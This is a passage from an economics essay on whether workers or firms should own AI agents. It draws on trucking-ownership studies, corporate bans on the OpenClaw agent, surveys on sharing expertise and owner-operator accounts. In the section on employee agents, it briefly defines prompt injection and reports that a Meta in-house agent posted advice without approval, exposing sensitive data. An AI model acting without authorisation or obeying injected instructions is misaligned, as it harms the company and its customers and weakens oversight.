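Workers own less than the theory would suggest, since firms own nearly all the equipment their employees use. Bengt Holmström objected in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1998) that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Firms evidently have reasons for owning assets beyond those in the model, so some may insist on owning an agent even where the worker would take better care of it.

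### What on-board computers did to truck ownership

In American trucking, drivers who own their trucks often work for the same company as drivers who do not. *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) tests the theory using this mix of ownership and the arrival of a new monitoring device in the late 1980s.

Before then, a trucking company knew little about a truck on the road except whether it arrived on time. A company driver could speed, wear out the engine and use the time saved for a long break. The advantage of letting drivers own their trucks was that they paid for the wear themselves and so had reason to drive steadily.

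The disadvantage appeared after delivery, when the dispatcher wanted the truck to carry a load home. By custom, a truck's owner makes the final decision about where it goes. A company driver who quits far from base has to find his own way back, whereas an owner-operator can drive off. Baker and Hubbard quote an earlier book on the industry, in which refusals of loads were by far the most common complaint about owner-operators. Ownership gave these drivers bargaining power, which was a reason for companies to prefer their own trucks.

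The data come from the US Census Bureau's 1987 and 1992 truck surveys, which covered 19,308 and 35,204 tractor units, the trucks that pull trailers. The 1987 data fit the theory. Owners drove 21 per cent of the trucks that worked more than 200 miles from base, where careless driving is hardest to detect, but only 12 per cent of those that worked 50 to 200 miles away. Owner-drivers were also more common on trucks pulling trailers that seldom carry a return load, such as those for logs or livestock, because that left less to argue about.

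Hardly any trucks had on-board computers in 1987, but by 1992 companies could choose between two kinds. A trip recorder cost about $500 and stored the truck's speed, acceleration and fuel use for the company to read when the driver came back. An electronic vehicle monitoring system cost $3,000 to $4,000 and could also transmit the truck's location and carry messages between driver and dispatcher. Among trucks that ranged 500 miles or more from base, 35 per cent of those driven by company drivers had one of the two devices, compared with 10 per cent of those driven by owner-operators.

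Over the same five years, the share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6 to 10.1 per cent, a drop of about 30 per cent. To see how much of this the computers explained, Baker and Hubbard sorted the trucks into narrow groups by state, product, trailer and distance, such as long-distance food deliveries in refrigerated vans based in California. They then checked whether driver ownership fell most in the groups where computers spread fastest. Looking at changes within each group removes the effect of any permanent difference between groups, such as Californian food and Oregon timber.

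The main estimates use the 426 groups that had both kinds of driver in both years. A rise of 20 percentage points in computer use, roughly the industry-wide increase, was associated with an 8 per cent fall in the owner-operators' share, and a 15 per cent fall on long hauls. That accounts for a little over a quarter of the total decline.

However, companies might have installed computers where they were already using fewer owner-operators for other reasons. Baker and Hubbard made a second estimate, using only the differences in computer use that cargo type predicts. Companies that haul petroleum, for instance, want computers partly to reassure insurers, which has little to do with who owns the truck. The computers explain about half of the decline in this estimate.

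A simpler calculation that covered all 3,676 groups found an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Baker and Hubbard had expected problems with this calculation, because nearly half of the groups had no owner-operators in either year and so had none to lose. On short hauls, the main method gave the opposite result, which they attribute to grouping dissimilar trips together. The long-haul finding is the best supported, and "between a quarter and a half" is a plausible but quite uncertain range.

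Fuel records suggest that monitoring changed how people drove. Long-haul company drivers with trip recorders got 0.29 more miles per gallon than those without any computer. For owner-operators, who already had reason to drive well, the difference was only 0.13, though that estimate is rough because few of them had recorders. With recorders, companies could get careful driving without giving up control of the truck. Owner-operators could still refuse a load, but companies had less reason to tolerate it.

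### An agent with a trip recorder built in

A firm can log every file an agent opens, every message it sends and every payment it proposes. Software also doesn't wear out, so a firm has no need for workers to own their agents as a reason to take care of them. Workers who own agents therefore never had the advantage that truck owner-operators lost when a $500 device let firms monitor how drivers treated their engines.

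A log is less useful for judging how well somebody taught the agent. It would not show, for instance, whether more careful instructions would have led the agent to notice that a late payer was going bankrupt. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare setting an AI system's goals to writing an incomplete contract, because the designer cannot spell out everything that matters. Where teaching an agent takes judgement that nobody can easily check, the case for letting the teacher own it still holds even when there is a log. A client might instead pay for results, such as a percentage of the debts collected, but many results take years to appear or depend on luck.

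A refusal also hurts a firm less when it rents agents than when it rents trucks. A company with one truck in a distant city may have no other within reach, but a firm whose rented agent disappears can start another standard one within minutes. Renting is therefore less risky than it was for the trucking companies. According to a VoxEU essay on Hart's work, ownership loses its point when contracts cover everything and neither side gains from staying with the other, and being free to shop around is then more useful. Firms may therefore rent many agents for routine work, from whichever owner is cheapest that week. Those owners would have little bargaining power because firms could easily replace them, so a thriving rental market would be poor evidence that workers had kept theirs.

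Baker and Hubbard's *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), a companion study, examined whether manufacturers and shops ran their own trucks or hired a carrier. It found that the monitoring features of trucks' on-board computers pushed work towards the customers' own fleets, while the features that helped dispatchers put trucks to better use pushed it towards outside carriers. Outside specialists might gain in the same way if agents make it easier to handle work for many clients. But those specialists could be large companies with their own fleets of agents, just as an outside carrier could be a large company with its own fleet of trucks.

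### Why companies turn employees' agents away

OpenClaw was an early test of whether companies would accept employees' own agents. It is a free, open-source agent, released in November 2025, that runs on a person's own computer and can use that person's files and accounts. By February 2026 a Meta executive had told his team to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. The Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun banned it, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks and Data* (2026).

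In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received warnings against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some of their employees also could not use it on personal phones connected to the office network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

These rules concern one new program with known security flaws, and the Meta executive was speaking only to his own team, so companies might still accept an employee's agent after checking it. But several of the reasons for refusal would apply to any agent the company does not control.

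The first concern is confidentiality, because an agent has to read the company's records to do useful work, and if it runs on an employee's laptop or through her private account, those records leave the company's systems. Security is a related concern. An agent with an employee's access can do whatever she can do, and Krebs on Security (2026) warns that such tools blur the line between a trusted colleague and an insider threat. An outsider may be able to take over an agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page that it reads, which is called prompt injection. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* advises companies to state plainly whether staff may run personal agents under their work identities.

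If a worker's agent makes a mistake, the company pays for it. The investor Tunguz imagines a graduate who arrives on her first day with an agent she trained at university. He argues that the company is liable for any contract the agent signs and any code it installs. He cites a Utah law that bars a business from defending itself by saying that the AI made the offending statement. The company could ask the graduate to cover its losses, but she is unlikely to have the money.

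Connecting each agent to a firm's systems also takes work. A company with 500 employees could review one agent, link it to the payroll and sales systems, and test it again after each update. If every employee brought her own, the company would have to do this up to 500 times. A worker's agent would need to be considerably better than the company's standard one to justify the extra work.

Owning the agent doesn't remove these dangers. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reports that an in-house agent at Meta, similar to OpenClaw, posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. A colleague followed the advice, which gave employees access to sensitive company and customer information. But because Meta owned the agent, it could inspect it, restrict it or switch it off without asking anyone's permission. A company will value this residual control most when it cannot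 predict what an agent will do.

A company that turns away its employees' agents can buy agents rather than build them. Axios reported that Perplexity and Snowflake were already selling business agents, and that Perplexity was pitching its product as the more secure alternative to OpenClaw. Such products raise the firm's fallback in wage bargaining.

Some employees will ignore the rules. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI*, describes staff who set up agents at work without a security review, and Glaser, in *Why companies shouldn't ban OpenClaw*, argues that a ban only leads employees to hide what they are doing. An employee who hides her agent may finish her work by lunchtime, but she can hardly use the agent to argue for a raise or threaten to take it away.

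### Who owns an agent built at work

Economists who write about ownership usually separate a firm's assets from its people. A summary of the theory quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, counts machines, client lists, patents and copyrights as assets. Skills stay with the workers because nobody can buy or sell them. John Moore builds on this idea in *The Firm as a Collection of Assets*, arguing that a firm cannot own people, so it influences them by controlling the equipment they need.

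An agent moves part of a worker's skill across that line. When the bookkeeper writes down how she treats late payers, she turns something she knew into a file, which a firm can own. Sammartino similarly writes that companies have never owned the lessons in employees' heads, but that an agent makes those lessons visible and easy to copy.

An employer has a strong legal claim to such a file if an employee writes it as part of her job. Under the US Copyright Act, the employer owns the copyright in work that employees create within the scope of their employment, unless they have agreed otherwise in writing. The company's records remain confidential whoever owns the copyright. If the agent runs on the company's OpenAI account, the company is the customer, so the terms that let customers keep their rights in their input protect the company, not the employee.

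An employee who builds an agent at home may still not own it. California limits contracts that hand an employee's inventions to the employer, but only for inventions made entirely on the employee's own time, without the employer's equipment or trade secrets. The limit also excludes inventions that relate to the employer's business, and an agent that does the employee's own job probably does. A freelancer usually starts from a better position, since US law generally leaves the copyright with her unless she signs it away, which many clients will ask her to do.

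The hardest case is when an employee brings her own agent and it improves on the job. Sammartino asks whether the company may keep a copy when the employee leaves, and expects employment contracts to include clauses on this, as they already do for inventions.

Such a clause could matter more than formal ownership. In the earlier example, the bookkeeper earned $2,500 from the first builder and $2,000 from the second by teaching her agent. If the first builder may keep a working copy, it can do without her and pay her nothing. She would then earn only $2,000 for $3,000 of work, so she would not teach the agent even though she owns it. To make the teaching worthwhile, she would need to be paid for it in advance or keep the improved version on a machine the builder cannot copy from.

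### Clients who would rather rent

The objection that a firm would buy its own agent is weakest for small firms. Suppose that setting up a bookkeeping agent, keeping it current and checking its work costs $12,000 a year, however many sets of accounts it handles. A shop that would save $5,000 a year by using the agent would lose money by buying one. A bookkeeper who owns an agent and has twelve such clients spends $1,000 a year per client, so any annual fee between $1,000 and $5,000 leaves both her and the shop better off.

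As with the robots, competition among bookkeepers will push the fee down towards the $1,000 cost. A bookkeeper gets the work because she has an advantage over the shop's own efforts, but she can charge a good price only if she also has an advantage over her rivals. She may also lose her advantage over the shop. If a supplier brings out an agent that a shopkeeper can set up and check for $1,000 a year, the shop can manage without a bookkeeper.

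A specialist with many clients also has the strongest claim to own her AI agent. What she teaches it benefits all of them, whereas a single client that owned it would have little reason to share it with the others. Grossman and Hart describe a similar arrangement in insurance. An independent insurance agent owns her client list and keeps it if the insurer treats her badly, while an agent employed by the insurer doesn't own the list. A freelancer is in a similar position to the independent agent if her clients are loyal to her and she owns the records that make her good at serving them.

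### A legal right to send an agent

Even a freelancer with loyal clients needs access to accounts that other companies run. A bank or an online marketplace might let her log in by hand but block her agent. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines what would happen if the law protected an account holder's right to send an agent in her place. She could withdraw its authority at any time, and it could do only what she herself was allowed to do.

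Zhang and Xu's model has three parties: the user, the company that provides her agent, and the platform that runs the account. If the platform can block the agent, the user and the agent company can achieve nothing without its consent. With a protected right, they can still do part of the work when the platform refuses to cooperate, which improves their fallback. The model divides the gains by the Shapley value, as Hart and Moore did. For any given level of investment, the user and the agent company each gain a sixth of what they could make without the platform, and the platform loses a third. If they could make 30, the user and the agent company would each gain 5 and the platform would lose 10.

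The right also encourages the user and the agent company to put more effort into making the agent work well on that platform, but the effect is modest. In a simulation with invented values, the three parties' total falls 19.5 per cent short of the best achievable when the platform has a veto, and 17.5 per cent short when the user has the right.

One reason to keep some limits is that agents can leak other people's data or overload the platform. Zhang and Xu therefore prefer to protect only agents that pass a safety standard, which cuts the shortfall to 9.5 per cent. But at the best standard, agent companies might not find it worthwhile to comply without a subsidy or other help.

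An employee would gain little from this right as it stands, because she works in her employer's accounts and only the employer can authorize an agent to use them. The bookkeeper's clients could appoint her agent to work in their bank accounts, and the banks could not refuse it merely for being software, but the clients could appoint a rival's agent just as easily.

A freelancer who finds work through an online marketplace would benefit most from the right, because the account is her own. If the marketplace tried to ban outside agents and charge her for its own, she could keep using hers. She would have more bargaining power with the marketplace but not with her customers, who could still hire somebody else.

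## Agents trained on a worker's own expertise

Customers can easily replace a bookkeeper whose agent runs on the same model as everybody else's. She would be harder to replace if her agent could do something the others could not. Three years of her corrections might have trained it to distinguish builders who pay late because they are about to go out of business from those who pay late because the town council is slow to pay them. An agent like this is the strongest case for individual ownership, because the scarce expertise comes from the worker herself.

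In the earlier wage example, a firm could produce 50 with a standard agent. Suppose it could produce 80 with an agent that has the bookkeeper's corrections, and only she could supply those corrections. If she refused to hire out her agent, the firm would produce 30 less, so with equal bargaining strength she could charge 15 more than the owner of a standard agent.

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that know-how is hard to sell because a buyer cannot judge information before seeing it and has no reason to pay for it afterwards. The agent also helps with this problem, since a client can judge it by its results without reading its instructions. It can also serve a dozen clients at once. The course description for Harvard Business School's *Navigating Your Worth* (2026) makes a similar case for treating expertise as an asset, but warns that easy copying could destroy its value if nobody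 protects it.

The 15 will last only if the firm can neither get the same knowledge from another worker nor keep a copy of hers.

### What workers know and what they would hold back

In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) surveyed 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific, a paid survey website. More than 80 per cent said they had knowledge that wasn't in their company's documents, in areas such as dealing with clients and managing projects. About 60 per cent said their prompts to personal AI accounts contained information their employer could use.

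The researchers then showed each person one of two short videos, chosen at random. Both described AI systems that handle customer calls, file expense reports and make slides. Only the treatment video added that employers can train such systems on recordings of the people who do the work now. Afterwards the researchers asked how willing people were to share what they knew.

| Unwilling to give the employer | Control video | Treatment video |
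|---|---|---|
| Detailed documentation of their work | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| A recorded demonstration of their skills | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| Additional monitoring data | 19.5% | 24.2% |
| Work-related messages from personal accounts | 18.2% | 23.9% |
| Prompts from personal AI accounts | 17.9% | 24.0% |

Averaged across the questions, unwillingness rose by about a third. Only the result for documentation would be statistically significant on its own, and the effect on recorded demonstrations could easily be due to chance. Even after watching the treatment video, no more than a quarter of workers refused any given request.

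These answers are stated intentions, and people might act differently at work. The latest version of the study, from March 2026, adds a choice with money at stake. The researchers offered 971 Prolific participants a $10 bonus for their past survey data, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. Of those who had learned that AI systems could be trained on such data, 41 per cent turned the money down, compared with 25 per cent of the control group. Some of them may have been protecting their privacy rather than their future earnings.

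The 2025 survey also asked what people would charge to complete a 100-minute questionnaire that would help build an AI model of their own answers. The control group wanted $49 on average. Those warned that the researchers might use somebody else's answers if the price was too high wanted $37. The researchers assigned the warning at random, so it probably explains much of the difference. People seem to understand that their data is worth less when others can supply something similar.

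Even so, they preferred to sell their work data alone. The researchers described three policies to the people who had seen the treatment video. About 70 per cent liked the right to sell their own work data, according to the text of the 2025 draft, though its chart shows 64 per cent. Only 46 per cent liked joint ownership with their colleagues, and the same share liked a ban on using work data to develop AI. More than two thirds would not have taken any pay cut to get individual ownership, and the average person would have given up about 2 per cent of their salary.

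In a smaller experiment, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*) had 61 professionals in sales, marketing, management and human resources work through a realistic problem, such as an employee's private complaint about a manager. Software turned their answers, reasoning and conversations into a reusable "skill", a set of instructions for doing similar work. Thirty of 31 people agreed to share the skill with their organisation when it was meant for other professionals, and 23 of 30 agreed when it was meant for AI systems. Their answers to a further question, about contributing to a real repository, were broadly similar.

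Workers become warier of sharing what they know when AI is involved, but most still share it. This makes it harder for any one worker to charge for her knowledge, because a firm may need records from only a few of the people who do her job.

### Why holding back can hurt everyone

Cullen, Li and Li model this problem with one firm, several workers and two periods, such as this year and next year. At the start of each year, the firm agrees a wage with each worker. The worker then decides how much of her knowledge to use where the firm can record it. The contract cannot specify how much she must reveal, because the firm doesn't know what she knows. Neither side can commit to next year's wage in advance.

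After the first year, the firm trains an AI on its records. If it fails to agree with a worker in the second year, it can put the AI in her post. The AI's output is therefore the firm's fallback. The model sets the worker's own fallback at zero, so the wage formula becomes:

second-year wage = β × (what the worker produces − what the AI would produce)

If the AI would produce more than the worker, she gets nothing.

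Suppose the firm has three equally good workers, each of whom produces 100 a year when she uses everything she knows. The AI learns from the best record it has, and a full record would let it produce 60 in any of their jobs. With β at one half, each worker would earn 50 a year if there were no AI. Workers who don't know about the AI reveal everything and earn 50 in the first year but only 20 in the second.

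Workers who do know can hold back. Suppose a worker who hides half of what she knows produces half as much this year, and keeping things off the company's systems costs her 5 in effort. If everyone does it, the AI will produce only 30, and each worker will earn 35 next year instead of 20. But the firm expects this and pays less now. This year's work is worth only 45 after the cost of hiding, so the worker gets half of that, 22.5, plus 5 for her effort, or 27.5 in total.

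| | First-year wage | Second-year wage | Worker's total after cost of hiding | Firm's two-year profit per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Workers reveal everything | 50 | 20 | 70 | 130 |
| Workers hide half | 27.5 | 35 | 57.5 | 87.5 |

When workers hide their expertise, both they and the firm end up worse off than if the AI did not exist. The workers would have done better if they had all revealed everything, but once the first-year wage is fixed, each gains by hiding as long as the others do. Cullen and colleagues prove that in a more extreme case, where a worker loses nothing by hiding, the workers reveal nothing in the first year. In such cases the firm would gain by promising not to train on its workers' records, if the workers could believe the promise.

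Hiding also fails to protect the third worker's wage if the other two have already revealed everything. The AI will produce 60 anyway, so she would only waste the 5. In many jobs, hiding costs far more than that. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expertise capture in workplace AI* that an employee who works through an AI assistant may have to give it up to keep her methods out of its records. If hiding cost 20 in this example, the third worker would do better to reveal everything.

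A worker whose knowledge nobody else has can do much better, because the firm cannot train a useful AI without her. Suppose the firm has only one worker, who cannot hide what she knows. In the model, working the first year lowers her wage in the second from 50 to 20. If she points this out before she starts, her first-year wage rises from 50 to 80, which exactly makes up for the loss. She might get more if the AI could also help in other people's jobs. But she has to foresee the loss and collect the money before the firm has her records.

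### Selling records separately

If the law gave each worker ownership of her own records, the policy that most respondents liked, she would no longer have a reason to hide anything. The firm could not use her records without her agreement, and fuller records would sell for at least as much. The output lost to hiding would return. But the price she could charge would depend on how much worse the AI would be without her records.

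If a firm trained an AI on the records of one of two bookkeepers, Ana or Ben, the AI would be worth 80 to the firm. Training it on both sets of records would make it worth 100. If the two sold their records separately, Ana's would add only 20, because the firm could have an AI worth 80 without her. With equal bargaining strength, she would get half of that 20, or 10. Ben would get 10 for the same reason, and the firm would keep 80. If they sold as a bloc, a refusal would leave the firm with no AI, so together they would get half of the 100, or 25 each.

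If Ana and Ben knew the same things, either set of records would make the AI worth 100, and the other set would add nothing. If they sold separately, neither would get anything, however well they negotiated. In other cases, though, sellers can earn more separately than together.

| What Ana and Ben know | AI with one set of records | AI with both | Each gets, selling separately | Each gets, selling as a bloc |
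|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same things | 100 | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Mostly the same things | 80 | 100 | 10 | 25 |
| Different things | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Things that are of little use apart | 20 | 100 | 40 | 25 |

Cullen and colleagues assume that one worker's records never make another's more valuable, which rules out the last row. That row could apply to an engineer who designs a machine and a technician who knows how it fails in the field. Either could ruin the AI by refusing to share their records, so each can charge a lot. Two call-centre workers who answer the same questions belong near the top of the table. Ana and Ben, who use the same methods but have different clients, might fall in between.

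Owning the records does not protect their wages either. Suppose Ana and Ben also work for the firm. Each produces 90 a year and would earn 45 without the AI. The AI can do either job, producing 80 if the firm has one set of records and 100 if it has both. If Ana refuses to deal, the firm loses her labour and her records. It can still produce 80 in her job with an AI trained on Ben's records, while Ben produces 90 in his, for a total of 170. If she agrees, the AI produces 100 in each job, for a total of 200. Her refusal reduces output by only 30, so she gets half of that, or 15.

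Ben gets 15 by the same calculation. Each payment covers both labour and records, and is a third of what the worker earned before the AI. Ana cannot prevent this by withholding her records, because Ben's are enough to put an AI worth 80 in her post, and Ben is in the same position. Cullen and colleagues call this a competition externality because each worker considers how a sale affects her own pay but not her colleague's.

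If the two bargained as a bloc over both their labour and their records, the firm would lose all 200 by failing to agree. They would get 100, or 50 each, which is 5 more than without the AI. (A real bloc would also have to agree on how to divide the money between its best and its weakest members.)

Individual ownership works best for a worker who knows things nobody else at the firm or on the market knows. Many workers may overestimate how much of their knowledge is unique. The survey asked workers whether they knew things the company had not written down, but not whether a colleague knew them too.

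### What stays behind when a worker leaves

Ana's power to refuse also depends on the firm being unable to use her records without her permission. Ekelhart and colleagues explain why it may be impossible to prevent such use after the fact. Their example is a customer-support worker who overrules an assistant's reply and grants a customer an exception for hardship.

The system logs the original reply and the correction. A quality team approves the correction as a reference answer and stores it where the assistant can look it up. Both versions can also be added to training data showing which replies people prefer. The company may then train a model on that data and later use the model to build its successor. If the worker leaves, she keeps her knowledge of when to grant an exception, but the assistant can still apply it without her.

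Each step makes it harder to take her contribution back. A company can find and delete a stored answer if it has recorded who wrote it. A summary that combines her judgement with a client's details is harder to divide. Once a model has learned from thousands of corrections by many people, it contains no separate item that belongs to her. Methods for making a model forget particular material can damage its other abilities, and their success is hard to verify. Deleting the original log does not remove what the model has already learned from it. Ekelhart and his co-authors give the example of a company that keeps logs for only 90 days but trains a model on them in the second week.

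A right to withdraw would therefore give the support worker little bargaining power if she gained it on the day she left, because her records would already be part of the firm's fallback in the wage formula. European data law does not solve this problem, since its right to take one's data elsewhere covers personal data the person provided but not what a system has inferred from it.

Ekelhart and colleagues propose that systems record who contributed each item when it is added, and store the general lesson separately from the case that prompted it. A departing bookkeeper could then take the rule "give builders two more weeks if a council owes them money" and leave behind the client's name and figures. Nobody yet knows whether software can reliably separate the lesson from the case. A freelancer can do part of this now by keeping her instructions on her own machine from the start, although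 her examples would still contain her clients' data.

Experts have more at stake than beginners. The best-known evidence is a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom received an AI assistant trained on successful workers' conversations. According to Ekelhart and colleagues' account of it, the assistant raised productivity by 15 per cent on average, and by more among beginners and less skilled workers. A beginner with such an assistant is a better substitute for an expert than a beginner alone, so the firm loses less if the expert asks for too much and leaves.

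### Who owns the copy and who gets paid

Some companies have tried to let people control a digital copy of themselves or their skills. Drago and Laine's Workshop Labs wanted users to benefit from the work of the private AIs it built from their skills. There are no public figures on what users earned before Thinking Machines absorbed the company in April 2026, so it provides no evidence that people can live off such an AI. It also shows how much users depend on the supplier. A user can take the examples she owns to another company, but if she used them to adjust the first company's model, she may have to start again.

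Screen actors have firmer rights because they bargained for them. In 2023 their American union, SAG-AFTRA, won a contract that requires an actor's consent before a studio creates or uses a digital replica, though it does not make the actor the owner of the files. If a studio scans an actor during a production and uses the replica in the same film, it pays for the days the actor would have worked in person. The minimum day rate in the last year of that contract was $1,246, so a scene that would have taken three days would cost at least $3,738. The contract leaves the price of a replica made from existing footage to negotiation.

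This arrangement keeps the replica from being cheaper than the actor, at least for days covered by the minimum, but it cannot make a studio hire that actor. A star has more to withhold. Harvard Business School cites the film *Here* (2024), in which an AI model built from old footage showed Tom Hanks at ages from 18 to 80. A studio that wanted a young Tom Hanks could not have used another actor's footage.

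The clothing chain H&M went further towards individual ownership. In March 2025 it announced plans for digital twins of 30 fashion models, who would own the rights to their twins and could let other brands use them. H&M said it would pay the models for each use at rates negotiated with their agencies, much as it does for photographs, but it did not publish the rates. A twin could earn money for a model while she worked elsewhere. But a brand that finds her price too high can use another model's twin or an invented face. That summer, a Guess advertisement in American *Vogue* featured a woman whom an agency had generated entirely with AI.

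Employees who teach their employers' agents usually have much weaker claims. In China, companies have begun to turn employees' habits and decisions into agent skills, a practice called "skill distillation". *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (Qu and Han, 2026) describes colleague.skill, an open-source program by Zhou Tianyi, a researcher in Shanghai. It uses a team's records in workplace apps to write weekly reports and review code. Zhou wanted to preserve his team's knowledge, but people soon began talking about "refining colleagues".

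Companies that copy employees' skills collect records such as messages, procedures and mouse movements, remove sensitive details, train a system on the rest and give it the routine work. The company controls the resulting system. Qu and Han say employees are largely excluded from the gains, and give no figures for payments to those whose skills are copied. One lawyer told them that training on employees' data needs specific consent, and that employees can restrict its use after they resign. Another pointed out that workers may feel unable to refuse an employer.

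In the clearest example of a payment in their report, a court in Hangzhou ordered a company to pay 261,000 yuan, about $38,300, after it cut a worker's salary by 40 per cent and later dismissed the worker on the grounds that AI could do the job more efficiently. The money was for the lost job rather than for the worker's knowledge. The ruling makes it more expensive to replace an employee, but it does not give the employee part-ownership of whatever does the job next.

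In the United States, Meta told its employees in April 2026 that it would record their clicks, typing and screens to train agents. Employees told Qu and Han that the software was already running and that they could not opt out. For *Appropriating Intelligence*, Quintos (2026) interviewed workers at Philippine outsourcing firms and found that companies were also systematically capturing these workers' unwritten knowledge in AI systems.

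In these examples, people whose faces or voices customers recognise get the best terms. An unauthorised copy of Tom Hanks is legally risky and easy to spot. Nobody would recognise the bookkeeper's way of handling late payers, and she has no comparable right to stop others from using it.

### How long the knowledge stays scarce

Even if the bookkeeper keeps her instructions secret, each decision her agent makes reveals something about them. Suppose it gives late payers two more weeks whenever a town council owes them money. A client who keeps a log could infer that rule from a few dozen invoices, or ask a standard model to do it. The signs the agent uses to tell that a builder is about to go bankrupt would take longer to work out, because few builders go bankrupt in a given year. So the rules an agent applies most often, which save clients the most work, are also the easiest to copy.

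In the earlier example, the bookkeeper spent time worth $3,000 teaching her agent about builders and collected $4,500 from two clients. If the clients paid evenly over a year, she would recover her $3,000 in eight months. If they learned to imitate the agent after six months and stopped paying, she would have collected only $2,250 and lost $750. With ten such clients she might recover the $3,000 within weeks, but there would also be ten logs that could be used to imitate the agent.

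The bookkeeper could forbid her clients to train on her agent's output, as OpenAI forbids its users to build competing models with its output. But she would struggle to notice a breach, let alone prove one in court. US copyright protects the wording of her instructions but not the method they describe, and trade-secret law generally allows a rival to work out a method from results obtained honestly. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) consider nine policies in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, including intellectual property protection for workers' expertise. Such protection could stop a client from copying her agent, but it would be less effective against another bookkeeper who had learned the same lesson from her own clients and was willing to sell it at a lower price.

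Once several people can sell the same knowledge, its price falls towards the cost of copying it, which is close to nothing. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues this about information in general and concludes that most of the value goes to those who can gather and process information on a large scale. A company that supplies bookkeeping agents to 50,000 small businesses might learn more about late payers in a month than one bookkeeper does in her career, if its contracts let it use the data.

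Some knowledge keeps its value longer because it changes often, so copies of it go out of date. When a builder takes on a new partner or a council starts to pay on time, last year's instructions become wrong. Cullen and colleagues expect even very capable AI systems to need examples from the particular workplace, though they accept that such systems might one day learn this knowledge for themselves. Until then, a bookkeeper who talks to her clients every week can keep her agent more up to date than agents that imitate it.

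But then her income depends on what she adds each month. If the agent earns $400 a month more than a standard one while she updates it, but loses that advantage within six months after she stops, most of the $400 is pay for her continuing work. The agent lets her sell that work to more clients than she could serve by hand. It would not support her for long if she could no longer do the work, or if the clients' own agents contacted the builders directly.

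## Owner-operator truckers and owners of self-driving cars

American truckers have owned the machines they work with for generations. An owner-operator is a driver who owns or is buying a truck and works as a contractor rather than an employee. A truck is a more secure asset than the bookkeeper's agent because nobody can copy it and its owner can sell it. But many owner-operators rely on a carrier (a trucking company) to find freight, so their accounts are good evidence of what a machine is worth to a worker when someone else controls access to customers.

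### Who finds the load and who pays for the wait

An owner-operator who works for a carrier leases a truck to the carrier and drives it. The carrier holds the contracts with shippers and the operating authority, the federal registration that a business needs to haul other people's goods for pay. It offers the driver loads at a rate per mile or for a percentage of the shipper's payment. The driver uses that money to pay for fuel, repairs, the truck loan and several kinds of insurance, while the carrier normally insures against injury to the public. If a warehouse keeps the driver waiting for five hours, the loan payment is still due, and the driver gets only the waiting fee, if any, that the carrier has agreed to pay.

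Other owner-operators get their own operating authority. They can deal with shippers directly, though many find loads through brokers, who keep part of the shipper's payment. They also have to buy their own liability insurance, at least $750,000 of it for ordinary freight.

Federal truth-in-leasing rules govern the lease between a driver and a carrier. The lease must be in writing, state the pay, list who bears each cost and explain every deduction. The carrier must pay within 15 days of receiving the delivery papers, and a driver who is paid a percentage of the revenue can ask to see what the shipper paid. A carrier may not require drivers to buy goods or services from it as a condition of the lease. It must return any deposit it owes within 45 days after the lease ends.

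The rules set no minimum rate and don't oblige the carrier to offer any loads. They also require that the carrier have exclusive possession, control and use of the truck during the lease. Grossman and Hart defined ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, and the driver gives up much of that right by signing the lease. Drivers can usually still refuse a load, which was the carriers' main complaint in Baker and Hubbard's study, but drivers who often refuse may wait longer for the next offer.

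*Independent Contractor Benchmarking* (Hosted, 2026) presents a survey of drivers by ATBS, which provides business services to owner-operators. About 69 per cent had become owner-operators for the higher earning potential, and only 23 per cent for the choice of loads. When ATBS asked what one thing they would change about the industry, 36 per cent picked the transparency of freight rates, more than twice as many as picked any other answer.

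### A year's accounts

ATBS also publishes average accounts for its clients.

| Average owner-operator, 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Miles driven | 94,802 |
| Revenue | $167,259 |
| Fixed costs, such as truck payments, permits and insurance | $34,703 |
| Variable costs, mainly fuel and repairs | $64,619 |
| Net income | $71,808 |

Fuel cost about 50 cents a mile, or $47,400 for the year, and maintenance cost another $14,222. The lines don't add up exactly because ATBS averages each one separately and leaves out clients who reported nothing on that line.

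The American Transportation Research Institute, an industry research body, estimated in 2024 that company drivers cost carriers 77.9 cents a mile in wages and 18.8 cents in benefits. *Findings on Common Leasing Arrangements Available to Drivers of Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Rush, Brock and colleagues, 2025), the final report of the federal Truck Leasing Task Force, cites these figures. At those rates, a company driver who covers 94,802 miles would get about $73,900 in wages and $17,800 in benefits.

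The average owner-operator therefore ended the year about $2,000 behind on pay alone, and nearly $20,000 behind with benefits included. The second figure is too high, since ATBS's costs already include health and accident insurance that owners buy themselves. Part of the truck payment may also build equity in the truck. But owners also pay the employer's half of Social Security and Medicare taxes, about $5,000 on this income.

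The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures cover different years and different drivers, but the average owner seems to have earned roughly a driver's wage, with little return on the truck. By the user-cost formula, at 8 per cent interest, somebody with $100,000 of their own money in a truck should earn $8,000 a year on top of that wage.

ATBS's average also leaves out many of the drivers who did worst. It covers only clients who stayed with the same carrier, or under their own authority, for the whole reporting period, and it drops those whose incomes were far above or below the average. According to FreightWaves' *ATBS*, incomes barely moved between the two years, and the $64,000 that the firm first reported for 2024 was calculated before a recent change in its method.

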